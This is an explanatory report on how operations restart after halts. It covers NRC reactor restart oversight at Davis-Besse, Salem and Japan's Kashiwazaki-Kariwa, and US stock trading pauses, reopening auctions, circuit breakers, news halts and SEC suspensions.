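Finally, the panel sends the regional head a written recommendation with its reasons. Two senior headquarters officials must agree before the regional head can authorise the restart. If the NRC ordered the shutdown, its executive director or the commissioners may also have to approve the restart. The process has no time limit, and nothing in it lets a plant restart because the NRC has taken too long.

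Closer oversight usually continues for three to six months after the restart. The panel reviews the plant's performance every quarter and can recommend an extension. Before the plant returns to normal oversight, the licensee must have operated it safely, shown overall improvement and put an effective long-term programme in place. Meanwhile, inspectors at the company's other plants watch for equipment becoming less reliable because money has gone to the troubled plant.

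### Davis-Besse, 2002 to 2004

FirstEnergy shut its Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on 16 February 2002 to refuel it and inspect the lid of the reactor vessel. In March workers found that boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten a cavity through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the reactor's pressure. The NRC issued a confirmatory action letter within days and set up a Chapter 0350 panel at the end of April.

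The company replaced the damaged lid with an unused one from a cancelled plant in Michigan. If the only restart criterion had been a sound lid, Davis-Besse could have restarted within the year. But staff had seen deposits from acid leaks for years without tracing them to the source. The company's own inquiry concluded that managers had put production first and done the minimum the regulations required. The panel's checklist therefore included the company's inspection programmes, how it corrected known faults and how effective its management was.

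The long shutdown also revealed faults unrelated to the lid. After a pipe break, debris could have blocked the screen through which emergency pumps draw water, or damaged the high-pressure pumps that inject water into the reactor. FirstEnergy enlarged the screen and modified the pumps before restarting.

The NRC authorised the restart on 8 March 2004, just over two years after the shutdown. The same day, it ordered annual outside assessments of the plant's operations, engineering, corrective action programme and safety culture for five years. The agency evidently did not want to rely on a single judgement about the managers, made while the plant was idle.

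The Davis-Besse case also led the NRC to change Chapter 0350. As its title indicates, NRC's *Oversight of Operating Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition with Performance Problems* (2001) mainly covered plants already known to perform poorly. The NRC had rated Davis-Besse a good performer until workers found the cavity. In June 2005, on the advice of its Davis-Besse task force, the agency revised the entry conditions so that a significant event could be enough to place a plant in the process. A further revision in December 2006 covered safety culture more fully.

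### Why managers are harder to test than breakers

The NRC required a 31-ounce test for Salem's breakers, which anyone with the right gauge could repeat and get much the same reading. Inspectors can't measure a company's willingness to investigate an awkward result this way, so they have to infer it from documents, interviews, surveys and the company's handling of past problems. Two competent inspectors may weigh that evidence differently.

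A shutdown removes some of the best evidence of how managers balance safety against output, because a plant that is already shut has no output to lose when a fault appears. Chapter 0350 acknowledges that many of the NRC's performance indicators mean little while a reactor is idle, and that several stay invalid after the restart until the plant has run long enough to produce reliable figures. Staff also know during a Chapter 0350 shutdown that inspectors are watching them closely, which may improve their conduct while the inspectors are there.

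After the Salem failures, NRC staff studied general operating criteria that would have covered management philosophy, communication, staffing and maintenance, much as existing criteria cover reactor design. According to the NRC, a task force surveyed the existing rules, and the staff then recommended against new ones, preferring to fix any gaps within the existing rules. The agency continued to judge management plant by plant.

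Salem's later history is a reason to be cautious about such judgements. The NRC accepted in 1983 that the company had dealt with the underlying causes. By the 1990s both reactors were shut again, and GAO reported that the company had to address many long-standing safety problems before the NRC would let them restart. More than a decade had passed, so the 1983 assessment may have been right at the time. But an assessment of management can go out of date sooner than a repair to a pump, because a management team can lose its best people or its budget a year after passing the test.

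This supports staged restarts followed by outside assessments, as at Davis-Besse. It is a weaker argument for keeping a plant shut until its management has proved itself, because the most useful evidence can only come from running the plant.

### Japan changes the standard

After the meltdowns at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, all 54 of Japan's reactors went out of service. The seven at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a TEPCO plant on the opposite coast, were offline by 2012. LBC's *World's largest nuclear reactor restarts for first time since Fukushima disaster* notes that the earthquake and tsunami had not affected them. A restart criterion therefore could not have come from investigating what had gone wrong inside those reactors.

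Japan set up the Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012, and the authority's new safety standards became the legal criterion for restart the following year. They required companies to plan for core meltdowns, terrorist attacks, and larger earthquakes and tsunamis. The authority applied them to existing reactors, each of which had to pass a review of its design, construction plans and operating rules. A reactor that was lawful to run in 2010 could therefore need years of building work before it restarted.

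The authority can also refuse a restart. It did so for the first time under the new standards in November 2024, when it rejected Unit 2 of the Tsuruga plant because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. By June 2026 only 15 of the original 54 reactors had restarted, according to Yamaguchi's *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive waste plans* (2026). Owners have permanently closed many of the others.

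Even after passing the review, a power company by custom waits for the consent of the prefecture's governor and the nearest town or village before restarting a reactor. No statute requires this. Companies do it because they have safety agreements with local governments and because ignoring them would be politically damaging.

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's Unit 6 passed its safety review in 2017. In 2021 inspectors found serious failings in the plant's security, and the regulator barred TEPCO from operating it until the end of 2023. The governor of Niigata then had to decide whether to consent to a restart. In December 2025, almost eight years after the safety review, the prefectural assembly backed his consent, as reported in Newsbeast's *Η Ιαπωνία επαναλειτουργεί τον μεγαλύτερο πυρηνικό σταθμό του κόσμου*, a Greek article that draws on Reuters.

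TEPCO restarted the reactor in January 2026, a little later than planned because an alarm had malfunctioned during tests. The company intended to raise the reactor to about half power over a week, then stop it for inspections before going further. Equipment trouble forced a halt soon after the first start, and TEPCO started the reactor again in February, according to News On Japan's *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Plant Restarted*. The reactor returned to commercial operation on 16 April, after about 14 years, once the authority had certified its final check. Jiji Press' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Plant Restarts Commercial Operations after 14 Yrs* reports that this was about 50 days behind the original schedule.

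Under the new standards, the plant also needs a separate facility that could protect the reactor's containment if an attack disabled its other equipment, though this can be finished after the reactor restarts. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Delays Antiterror Facility Completion at Niigata N-Plant* reports that Unit 6 will have to stop if its facility is not finished by April 2031. A Japanese report, kenohcom's *柏崎刈羽原発6・7号機のテロ対策施設、東電が工事工程見直し*, gives TEPCO's previous provisional completion date as September 2031, five months after the deadline, and says TEPCO had confirmed that some of the concrete was uneven. On 26 November 2026 TEPCO said it was reviewing the construction schedule, and it has not set a new completion date. The announcement did not alter Unit 6's operating schedule. Unit 7 was still waiting to restart.

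Local consent gives a say to people who would bear much of the harm from an accident. Most of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's electricity goes to the Tokyo area, while Niigata residents worry about whether they could evacuate after an earthquake. The custom has no stated criteria, though. TEPCO could show the regulator that a wall was high enough, but no engineering work could oblige the governor to agree, and he had no deadline to answer.

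The standards also don't cover used-fuel storage, a problem that could stop the plant again. Unit 6's used-fuel pool is 88% full, Yamaguchi reports, and Japan has no permanent place to put the fuel. The plant's general manager said that without a solid plan for the fuel, generation "will stall sooner or later".

### Should the list be allowed to grow?

Companies can complain that inspectors who spend two years in a plant will find faults, and that every serious fault can become a new condition for restart. Salem's count of misclassified work orders rose from 35 to 873, largely because the definition had widened. A neighbouring reactor with the same undiscovered faults keeps running because nobody has inspected it as closely. The company pays for each extra month of shutdown, and its staff have a reason to be less candid if candour adds conditions.

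But a list fixed on the first day would have a worse defect. It could include only what people knew at the time, which in the worst cases was very little. At Davis-Besse it would have covered the hole in the lid and probably missed the emergency pumps. At Peach Bottom even the company underestimated its repair backlog. Once the NRC had found that a pump might fail in an accident, it could hardly authorise a restart just because the pump was not on the original list.

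Chapter 0350 partly answers the companies by fixing the test for adding an item while leaving the list open. A minor finding can wait for an ordinary inspection, but a white finding goes on the list. This works well for equipment, where analysts can estimate how much a fault adds to the risk of an accident. It works less well for the criterion about whether the NRC has assurance that a licensee "can or will" operate safely. The chapter does not specify how much assurance is enough, so an official can always want more.

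The companies' complaint has merit for those items. The NRC could address much of it by stating, when it adds a concern about management, what evidence would close the item before the restart and what it will check afterwards. The rule for equipment could stay as it is, because discovering a dangerous pump late doesn't make it any safer.

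## How a paused share reopens

After a trading pause in a US share, the exchange's computers collect orders and search for a price at which buyers and sellers can trade. If that price falls within a range the rules allow, the share reopens. Otherwise, the exchange extends the pause and widens the range.

### How a pause begins

Exchanges designed the limit up-limit down (LULD) system after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, approved the system as a pilot in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019. The exchanges and FINRA run it through the LULD Operating Committee, whose *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes the current rules.

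During regular trading hours, each share has a reference price, normally the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes. Trades may take place only within a price band around the reference price. For most of the day, the band for a share priced above $3 extends 5% either side if the company belongs to the S&P 500 or Russell 1000 index, and 10% if it doesn't. Shares priced at $3 or less have wider bands.

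A share enters a limit state when the lowest offer to sell falls to the bottom of the price band or the highest bid rises to the top. If the orders at that price neither trade nor disappear within 15 seconds, the listing exchange declares a five-minute pause. Most limit states end before the 15 seconds are up. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses.

A US share trades on many exchanges, but normally only its listing exchange, the one where the company has registered it for trading, can reopen it. The pause lasts at least five minutes. The listing exchange must then try to hold a reopening auction, and every other exchange must wait for the result. If the auction fails, the pause continues.

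### The auction, step by step

In ordinary trading, an exchange matches orders as they arrive. A reopening auction pools the orders from the pause and executes them together at a single price. NYSE Arca, an exchange that lists many exchange-traded funds, set out its procedure in the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change*, a 2016 notice in the US government's daily journal. It works like this:

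1. Traders submit orders. A limit order gives the worst price the trader will accept, while a market order accepts whatever price the auction produces.
2. The exchange publishes an indicative price, the price at which the most shares would change hands if the auction took place at that moment. It also publishes the imbalance, meaning the surplus of buy or sell orders, and the auction collar.
3. Five seconds before the scheduled reopening, the exchange stops processing cancellations and rejects some kinds of order that would add to the imbalance.
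4. The exchange checks that the indicative price is inside the collar and that the auction would fill every market order.
5. If the auction passes both checks, it takes place and ordinary trading resumes. If it fails either one, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes, widens the collar and returns to the first step.

The exchange publishes these figures partly to attract the missing orders. Someone who sees a surplus of sellers and a low indicative price may decide to buy. Bats BZX, another exchange, updates its auction figures every five seconds, according to the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Bats BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Granting Approval*. NYSE Arca created an order that can trade only against a surplus on the other side of the auction. It suits investors who are willing to fill a gap but don't want their order to stay in the market afterwards.

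### An auction that fails twice

Suppose a share has a reference price of $100 and a band from $95 to $105. Heavy selling keeps the lowest offer at $95 for 15 seconds, so the listing exchange declares a pause.

During the pause, sellers enter market orders for 4,000 shares. Other sellers offer 2,000 shares at $83 or more and 3,000 at $88 or more. Buyers want 2,000 shares at up to $91, 1,000 at up to $86, 3,000 at up to $83 and 4,000 at up to $80. The exchange adds up the orders that could trade at each price.

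| Price | Shares buyers would take | Shares sellers would supply | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $91 | 2,000 | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| $86 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| $83 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| $80 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The indicative price is $83, because more shares would trade there than at any other price.

The upper end of the collar is $105, the top of the band before the pause. The lower end is $90.25, which is $4.75 (5%) below $95, the limit that triggered the pause. Each extension lowers it by another $4.75. If no new orders arrive, the share reopens at the third collar.

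| Time since the pause began | Auction collar | Result at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $90.25 to $105 | Too low, so the pause continues |
| 10 minutes | $85.50 to $105 | Too low, so the pause continues |
| Just after 10 minutes | $80.75 to $105 | The share reopens |

During the first extension, NYSE Arca waits the full five minutes before holding an auction, even if an acceptable price appears earlier. In later extensions it holds the auction as soon as the orders pass both checks. The third collar takes effect at the start of the second extension, so the $83 price passes almost immediately. The share can therefore reopen before the 15-minute mark, when that extension would end if the orders still failed.

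The step stays at $4.75 because the exchange calculates it once. If it took 5% off each successive collar instead, the second collar would be $85.74, not $85.50. When the triggering limit is $3 or less, the step is 15 cents. NYSE Arca rounds down to the nearest permitted price and Bats rounds to the nearest one, so their collars can differ by a cent on some shares, though not in this example. The current technical rules of Cboe, the exchange group that now owns Bats, use the same steps.

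NYSE Arca widens the price range only on the side under pressure. The upper end stays at $105 because a price that has just fallen sharply may bounce back, and the exchanges did not want the auction to let buyers pay more than they could have paid before the pause. If buyers came to outnumber sellers and the indicative price rose to $107, NYSE Arca would extend the pause again, raise the upper end by $4.75 to $109.75, and leave the lower end where it was.

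The $83 reopening price becomes the new reference price. With a 5% band, the share can trade between $78.85 and $87.15 on any exchange. Unfilled limit orders from the auction remain available for ordinary trading. Traders cannot ask the exchange to review the auction price as a clear error, though they can do so for some ordinary trades.

### What a successful auction shows

The share in the example might have fallen because someone typed an extra zero in a sell order, a fund had to raise cash quickly, or investors learned that the company's main factory had burned down. The exchange applies the same two checks in each case, so the share can reopen even if the cause of the fall is unknown. Passing the checks means that enough buyers and sellers have agreed on a price close enough to the previous one, given how long the pause has lasted.

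Such a test would not be enough for a reactor, but a sudden price move poses a different danger. Someone may sell at $83 when other investors would have paid $88 if they had had a few minutes to respond. The auction gives those investors time to place orders, which removes much of that danger, whatever started the fall.

The comparison works less well when investors lack information that only the company has. If a company's factory has burned down and few people know, the auction can produce an orderly price that is badly wrong. Exchanges and the SEC have separate halts for unreleased news and suspected fraud.

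### 24 August 2015

The first severe test of the system came on Monday 24 August 2015. *US Equity Market Structure*, a paper from the fund manager BlackRock by Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), described it as the first real opportunity to assess the reforms that followed the flash crash. Before trading opened at 9:30 a.m., a fund tracking the S&P 500 had fallen more than 5% below Friday's close, according to the SEC staff research note *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015).

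Much of the trouble was in exchange-traded products. Most of these are funds that own a basket of shares and themselves trade on an exchange like a share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, nearly half of the securities the funds held did not start trading at the open on the New York Stock Exchange, so traders could not reliably value many of the baskets. The prices of some funds fell far below the value of their baskets.

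SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. There were 1,058 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of about three each, and 220 in other securities. Four in five exchange-traded products did not pause. Markets Media's *EMSAC Looks to Reduce Trading Halts* (2016) quotes a lower total of 773 from Venu Palaparthi of Virtu Financial, a trading firm. The staff's count is more useful because it separates the halts by type of security.

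If a security pauses three times in a morning, its first two reopening prices did not last. The price may have needed to fall further, or it may have recovered so quickly that it hit the top of its new band and triggered another pause.

The SEC staff's research note made no policy recommendations (Nadig, *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, 2015), but it drew attention to the lack of a uniform approach among exchanges (National Law Review, *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*, 2016). The exchanges described specific weaknesses in the reopening rules when they proposed changes the following year (SEC, *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twelfth Amendment*, 2016).

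The main weakness was a time limit. The listing exchange tried to hold an auction five minutes into the pause. If it had not reported a price after ten minutes, and had not declared a different kind of halt, every exchange could resume trading the share. Trading therefore resumed without an auction when buyers and sellers were having the most difficulty agreeing on a price.

The new price bands could then cause another pause. Without an auction price, the system went back to the reference price from before the pause and tripled the width of the band for 30 seconds. The share in the example would have had a band from $85 to $115. Buyers and sellers still could not trade at $83, and the share could have entered a new limit state at once and paused again 15 seconds later.

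An exchange could reopen a share with no buyers, or no sellers, on display. The system then had no midpoint from which to calculate a band, so the first trade could take place at any price if it came within five minutes.

### What changed in January 2017

The SEC approved the exchanges' proposal, Amendment 12, on 19 January 2017. The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) records that the amendment removed the ten-minute limit. A pause now continues until the listing exchange has reopened the share, and no exchange may resume trading without a price band.

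Before the change, a share whose auction kept failing started trading anyway. Now it stays paused until an auction succeeds, except in two situations.

If a technical fault prevents the listing exchange from reopening the share, other exchanges may reopen it, but only after at least ten minutes and with a new band in place. The new band centres on the limit that triggered the pause and is three times the usual width for the first 30 seconds. In the example, it would run from $80.75 to $109.25, so the share could trade at $83.

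The other exception applies to a share that is still paused in the last ten minutes of trading. The listing exchange tries to hold a closing auction for it instead of reopening it. NYSE Arca uses the most recently widened collar for that auction, because its normal closing collar would be too narrow for such a share.

The SEC approved NYSE Arca's matching auction rule the same day and Bats's a week later. NYSE Arca's previous collar for a share above $50 extended 3% either side of the last traded price, according to the approval order in the Federal Register (2017). A share that last traded at $95 could therefore have reopened only between $92.15 and $97.85.

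The exchange also used to adjust the indicative price to fit the collar before publishing it. With the orders in the example and a lower limit of $90.25, the adjusted price would have been acceptable, but buyers would have taken only 2,000 of the 9,000 shares on offer. Some of the market orders to sell would have gone unfilled and could then have pushed the price down again. Under the new rule, the exchange tests the unadjusted price and allows no unfilled market orders.

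The fund company Vanguard and the Investment Company Institute, a trade body for funds, submitted the two public comments on Amendment 12, both in support. One comment predicted that the amendment would make auction prices more accurate and another halt soon after reopening less likely. The exchanges planned to introduce the new auctions in the third quarter of 2017.

### Repeat pauses since 2017

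The annual totals cannot show whether that prediction came true, because a share that pauses five times in a day adds as much to the total as five shares that pause once each. Pauses rose from 8,787 in 2024 to 10,763 in 2025, but prices also became more volatile in most of the groups of securities that the LULD Operating Committee tracks. The increase could therefore have come entirely from more shares pausing for the first time.

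Trading pauses averaged 43 a day across the whole market in 2025, and fewer than two of those were in exchange-traded products. That is far fewer than on 24 August 2015, but that day was far from ordinary, and the 2025 average does not show how the auctions perform under similar strain.

The committee's figures show signs of some bad days. Over the year, unleveraged exchange-traded products that trade more than $2 million a day averaged 0.3 pauses a day during the main part of the session, but had none in that period on at least nine days in ten. That implies roughly 75 pauses on 25 days or fewer.

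Some of those pauses may date from April 2025, when US tariff announcements caused violent swings in share prices, but the annual averages do not show when the pauses occurred. A direct test of the 2017 changes would count how often each security paused again after reopening on those days and compare the result with August 2015. The figure of three pauses per affected product is a starting point.

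### Does the collar delay the true price?

Critics of the collar can argue that it delays people who need to sell even when there are willing buyers. In the example, there were buyers and sellers for 6,000 shares at $83 five minutes after the pause began, but the exchange made them wait at least five minutes more.

The delay grows with the size of the fall. The lower end of the *n*th collar in the example is:

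$95 × (1 − 0.05*n*)

Suppose the company really has lost half its value and investors agree that the share is worth $50. The ninth collar goes down only to $52.25, and the tenth, which goes down to $47.50, takes effect 45 minutes after the pause began. Until then, the exchange would be blocking trades at a price investors thought correct.

NYSE Arca argued in its notice that the exact size of the collar matters less when the collar can keep widening. That is true of the final price, since the collar eventually allows even a very large move, but the argument is weaker for the time the move takes.

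Defenders of the collar reasonably reply that the first price may come from very few traders. Suppose that during the first extension another investor offers to buy 7,000 shares at up to $88. Buyers and sellers can now trade 9,000 shares at $88, which is inside the second collar, so the share reopens at the ten-minute mark. Because the auction is so small, this one order raises the price by $5 per share for everyone who would have sold at $83.

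The wait helps only if new orders arrive. For a well-known company, a few minutes may be enough for investors to notice the pause and respond. Waiting is less likely to help a fund whose holdings are not trading, because buyers still cannot work out what the fund is worth.

Eric Noll, who chaired a subcommittee advising the SEC, thought the reopening auctions attracted too few participants. In August 2016 his group proposed replacing them, Markets Media reported. Trading would continue at the limit price for two minutes. If the limit state persisted, the exchange would stop matching orders for another two minutes while traders entered, changed or cancelled them. Trading would then resume. Palaparthi, who compared halts to pressing "ctrl-alt-delete", liked the idea of extending the limit state.

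This would have been quicker than an auction with several extensions, but trading would have resumed after four minutes whether or not enough buyers had appeared, much as it did under the ten-minute limit that the exchanges were trying to remove. One of the two letters on Amendment 12 urged the SEC to approve the amendment before considering Noll's proposal. The 15-second limit state and the five-minute pause are still in place.

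Waiting may help less at night, when fewer people trade. MEMX's *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025), a report on the exchange's poll of its members, suggested that overnight pauses might help a few of the more liquid shares, because an auction could give them a new reference price. For other shares, waiting five more minutes at 2 a.m. might bring no new orders.

In May 2026 the exchanges proposed price bands for trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. They acknowledged in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) that the bands could "inhibit price discovery to some degree". If a band kept blocking trades, the listing exchange could halt the share, which could then not reopen until after 4 a.m., when more buyers and sellers would be available.

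## Halts that end by the clock, on disclosure or by a regulator's decision

US shares also stop trading for reasons other than their own price bands. A steep fall in the market halts every share for at least 15 minutes. A single share may halt while its company publishes important news, and the SEC can suspend trading in a share for up to ten business days if it doubts the information investors are relying on.

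### Fifteen minutes for the whole market

A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading in all US shares and share options when the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls far enough below its previous close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. halts trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the rest of the day. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, so after a 7% halt, trading does not halt again unless the fall reaches 13%.

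When the 15-minute halt ends, the listing exchanges hold reopening auctions, and the other exchanges wait for new price bands. Some shares therefore reopen later than others. Nobody has to explain the fall or show that it is over. Exchanges adopted the first version of the system in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. According to IEX, a US exchange, the aim was to give people more information and a better chance to assess it.

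The market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, each time after a 7% fall, as COVID-19 spread. At the SEC's request, the exchanges and FINRA studied the halts with advisers from six financial firms. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the times of the halts to the second.

| Date | Halt began | Auctions began | Deepest fall that day | Fall at the close |
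|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

On 16 March the index was down 7% one second after the market opened, before most of its shares had completed an opening auction. More individual shares went into trading pauses after that halt than after any of the others.

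By most measures the reopenings went smoothly. Every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The reopening auctions were smaller than normal opening auctions, but on the three days with morning halts, the opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as an opening auction in January. Quotes became steadier soon after trading resumed. Some firms were unsure at first how each exchange handled orders during a halt. Shares reopened fastest on 18 March, when firms had been through three halts and the market had been trading for more than three hours.

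The MWCB Working Group concluded that the system had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. It recommended keeping the three levels and the 15-minute halt, and permanently adopting a set of rules that had run as a pilot since 2012.

There is good evidence that the halt mechanism worked, but less evidence that it calmed the market. The index fell further after all four halts. Nobody can observe how trading would have gone on those mornings without a halt, but prices are often unsettled just after the open, so some of the calm would probably have come anyway. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, later studied the same four halts and found, according to DerivSource, that on average selling pressure eased and prices became more informative once trading resumed. Both studies came from organisations with an interest in the system's reputation.

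The March halts also offer some evidence on whether auction collars prevent repeat pauses. NYSE Arca and Cboe's BZX exchange already used collars that widen with each extension. Nasdaq had no such collars and resumed trading immediately after collecting orders for five minutes, according to a notice published by Justia (2020). Exchange-traded products without the extendable collars were more likely to pause again within five minutes of reopening, and within 30 minutes. This is consistent with the collars preventing repeat pauses, though differences in the products each exchange lists could account for part of the gap. Nasdaq has since adopted extendable collars for market-wide halts.

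### China's four days

China introduced its own market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5%, and the fall reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. The same thing happened on 7 January. The authorities suspended the mechanism from 8 January.

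China's system, like the American one, reopened the market after 15 minutes regardless of why prices had fallen. But a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market until the next day, so anyone who wanted to sell had a strong reason to do so in the first few minutes after it reopened. In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC cited China as evidence that a circuit breaker can act as a magnet, because people hurry to trade before trading stops.

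The United States had a similar experience on 27 October 1997, the first time its circuit breaker halted the market. The Dow Jones index had fallen 350 points, or 4.54%, by 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for half an hour. After the market reopened, the index fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, triggering a second halt that closed the market for the day. According to the MWCB Working Group, the consensus afterwards was that the triggers had been too low and too close together, and that the prospect of closure may have added to the selling.

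The group found no such magnet in March 2020. On 11 March the index fell 6.07% without reaching the 7% trigger, and on 16 March it fell 12.18% without reaching the 13% trigger. Two days are weak evidence, and both triggers would have halted trading for only 15 minutes. Sellers can wait out a halt that short, but may rush to sell if they expect the market to stay shut overnight. The group had no data on falls close to 20%, the only US level that closes the market for the day, and drew no conclusion about it.

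### Waiting for the news

A news halt is for cases in which the company knows something that investors don't, and it lasts until the company has told everyone.

Nasdaq requires a company to warn its MarketWatch department at least ten minutes before announcing certain important news between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m. (Nasdaq, 2025). MarketWatch may then halt trading in the share, depending on how much the news might move the price. The company publishes the news during the halt, giving investors time to read it. Such a halt usually lasts at most 30 minutes, according to Securities Law Blog's *NASDAQ Issues New FAQ On MarketWatch News Submittals* (2024). Before trading resumes, Nasdaq gives traders five minutes to enter orders and then holds an auction.

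The exchange can also halt trading in a share while it asks the company for information, for example about whether the company still qualifies for its listing. Nasdaq's rules require the exchange to evaluate the answer promptly and decide whether a halt is appropriate. A company that doesn't answer may prolong the halt, because the exchange has no answer to evaluate.

Until recently Nasdaq had no auction collar for these halts, so the share could reopen at whatever price the orders produced. The SEC (2025) approved a collar on 4 February 2025. The collar covers several kinds of halt, but 98% of those in 2023 were for news. The SEC let Nasdaq choose the start date but required it to give traders at least seven days' notice.

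The order includes an example of a share that last traded at $100 before a halt at 1:30 p.m. The first collar runs from $90 to $110. At 1:35 buyers and sellers would trade at $122, so the exchange waits another five minutes and widens the collar to between $80 and $120. At 1:40 the price is still $122, so the exchange widens the collar again, to between $60 and $140, and the share reopens a second later.

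Nasdaq widens this collar on both sides because it cannot know which way the price will move before the news is out. It also uses larger steps than after a trading pause: 10% of the last price, then another 10%, then 20% each time. Cboe starts with 5% after similar halts. News such as a drug trial result can justify a large and lasting change in price, and small steps would only delay it. If the $100 share were really worth $50, Nasdaq's collar would reach that price 15 minutes after traders began entering orders, compared with 45 minutes for the collar used after an ordinary trading pause.

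Extensions could run into the end of the day. Nasdaq used to avoid this by scheduling no reopening after 3:30 p.m. Under the new rule, if Nasdaq is still collecting orders for a share at 3:50 p.m., it holds them for a special closing auction at 4 p.m. If it has not begun collecting orders by then, the share stays halted.

A news halt requires disclosure, but nobody has to verify the news. If the company lies, the auction can set a price based on the lie.

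### A suspension that expires

The SEC can suspend trading in a stock for up to ten business days when it believes investors and the public interest need protection. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, the agency may do so because a company has stopped filing reports, its press releases look doubtful, or someone may be manipulating the price. The SEC gives no warning before a suspension, and when the suspension ends, it does not comment on whether the company still has a problem, since it may be continuing a confidential investigation.

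A share listed on an exchange resumes trading as soon as the suspension ends. Over-the-counter shares trade instead through networks of dealers, who make the market by publishing quotes, the prices at which they will buy and sell. After a suspension, dealers may not publish quotes until one of two conditions is met.

To restart quoting, a broker-dealer (a firm that trades for customers and on its own account) usually reviews the company's information under the SEC's Rule 15c2-11, including its business, the people who control it, and its latest balance sheet and profit and loss statement. The firm then files Form 211 with FINRA, certifying that the information is accurate in all material respects and comes from reliable sources. Quoting can resume once FINRA has processed the form. Alternatively, a qualifying quotation system can do the review itself and publicly announce that it has done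 so.

Until then, brokers may not recommend the share or solicit orders for it. An investor can still ask a broker to buy or sell, but may struggle to find someone to trade with or get a fair price. The bulletin warns that shares with no market may be worthless.

The suspension therefore expires automatically, but the ban on quoting continues until a firm completes the review, which no firm is required to do. Securities Lawyer 101, a law-firm blog, claims that few suspended companies return to normal trading because few dealers will accept the liability of filing the form. The blog gives no count, but dealers have little incentive to file, since they take on the legal risk while most of the benefit goes to shareholders who want to sell.

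This can leave honest investors stuck with shares they bought before anyone suspected a problem. Letting dealers quote immediately would help these investors sell, but some of the new buyers would know no more than the investors did when they bought. The review gives those buyers some protection, but it relies on a private firm to vouch for facts that the SEC may still be investigating.

An exchange-listed share goes through no equivalent review when its suspension ends, even if the SEC had the same doubts about it. The exchange can partly make up for this by halting the share while it questions the company, but it has to decide to do so, whereas an over-the-counter share stays unquoted without any decision.

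### Why a market can reopen without a cause

In March 2020 people knew roughly why prices were falling, but no exchange could remove the cause. A rule that kept trading halted until the cause was gone would have shut the market for months. That would have done serious harm, because people who needed cash for wages or rent could not have sold their shares.

The harm from reopening too soon is also mostly financial, and much of it is a transfer between investors. If a share sold at $83 recovers to $88, the buyer gains the $5 that the seller loses. But a falling market can force indebted investors to sell, which pushes prices down further and may bankrupt firms whose business was sound. A single bad reopening is still unlikely to do irreparable damage.

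Trading also produces the information people lacked when it stopped. Each price shows what someone was willing to pay after hearing the latest news, and the exchange can watch the results from the first second. If the fall resumes, another halt can follow, but the market-wide protection has gaps. After a halt at 7%, the next comes only at 13%, and neither level triggers a halt after 3:25 p.m. Individual shares can still pause within those gaps for most of the day.

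These arguments assume that prices are informative. They are much weaker when a company may have invented its accounts, which is when Rule 15c2-11 requires a review of the evidence. They fail if the equipment that produces the prices is faulty.

### When the equipment fails

On 22 August 2013 Nasdaq halted trading in all the shares it listed for about three hours because of a fault in the system that combines quotes and trades from every exchange and sends them to the market. Nasdaq later said that a surge of data and repeated connection attempts from NYSE Arca had overloaded the system, and that a hidden software flaw had stopped the backup from taking over.

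A 15-minute clock would have been useless here, because waiting does not repair software. An auction would not have been a safe test either, because traders decide what to bid partly by looking at current quotes, which the broken system could not deliver. If Nasdaq had reopened and relied on a second halt to catch any trouble, firms with their own direct data feeds could have traded against people who were seeing old prices.

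According to Nasdaq, its staff dealt with the technical problem in the first half hour and spent the rest of the halt working out with other exchanges, regulators and trading firms how to restart in an orderly way. So trading could resume only once the problem was resolved and every firm connected to the system was ready.

The UTP Plan, the exchanges' agreement on sharing data for Nasdaq-listed shares, now sets out a procedure for such failures. Where feasible, the listing exchange first consults the operator of the data system and the other exchanges about how far the problem extends and what they are doing to fix it. If it halts trading, it sets the time for resuming and declares the restart on its own good-faith judgement. In 2013 Nasdaq was both the listing exchange and the operator of the failed system, so it was responsible for the failure and also judged whether the system was ready.

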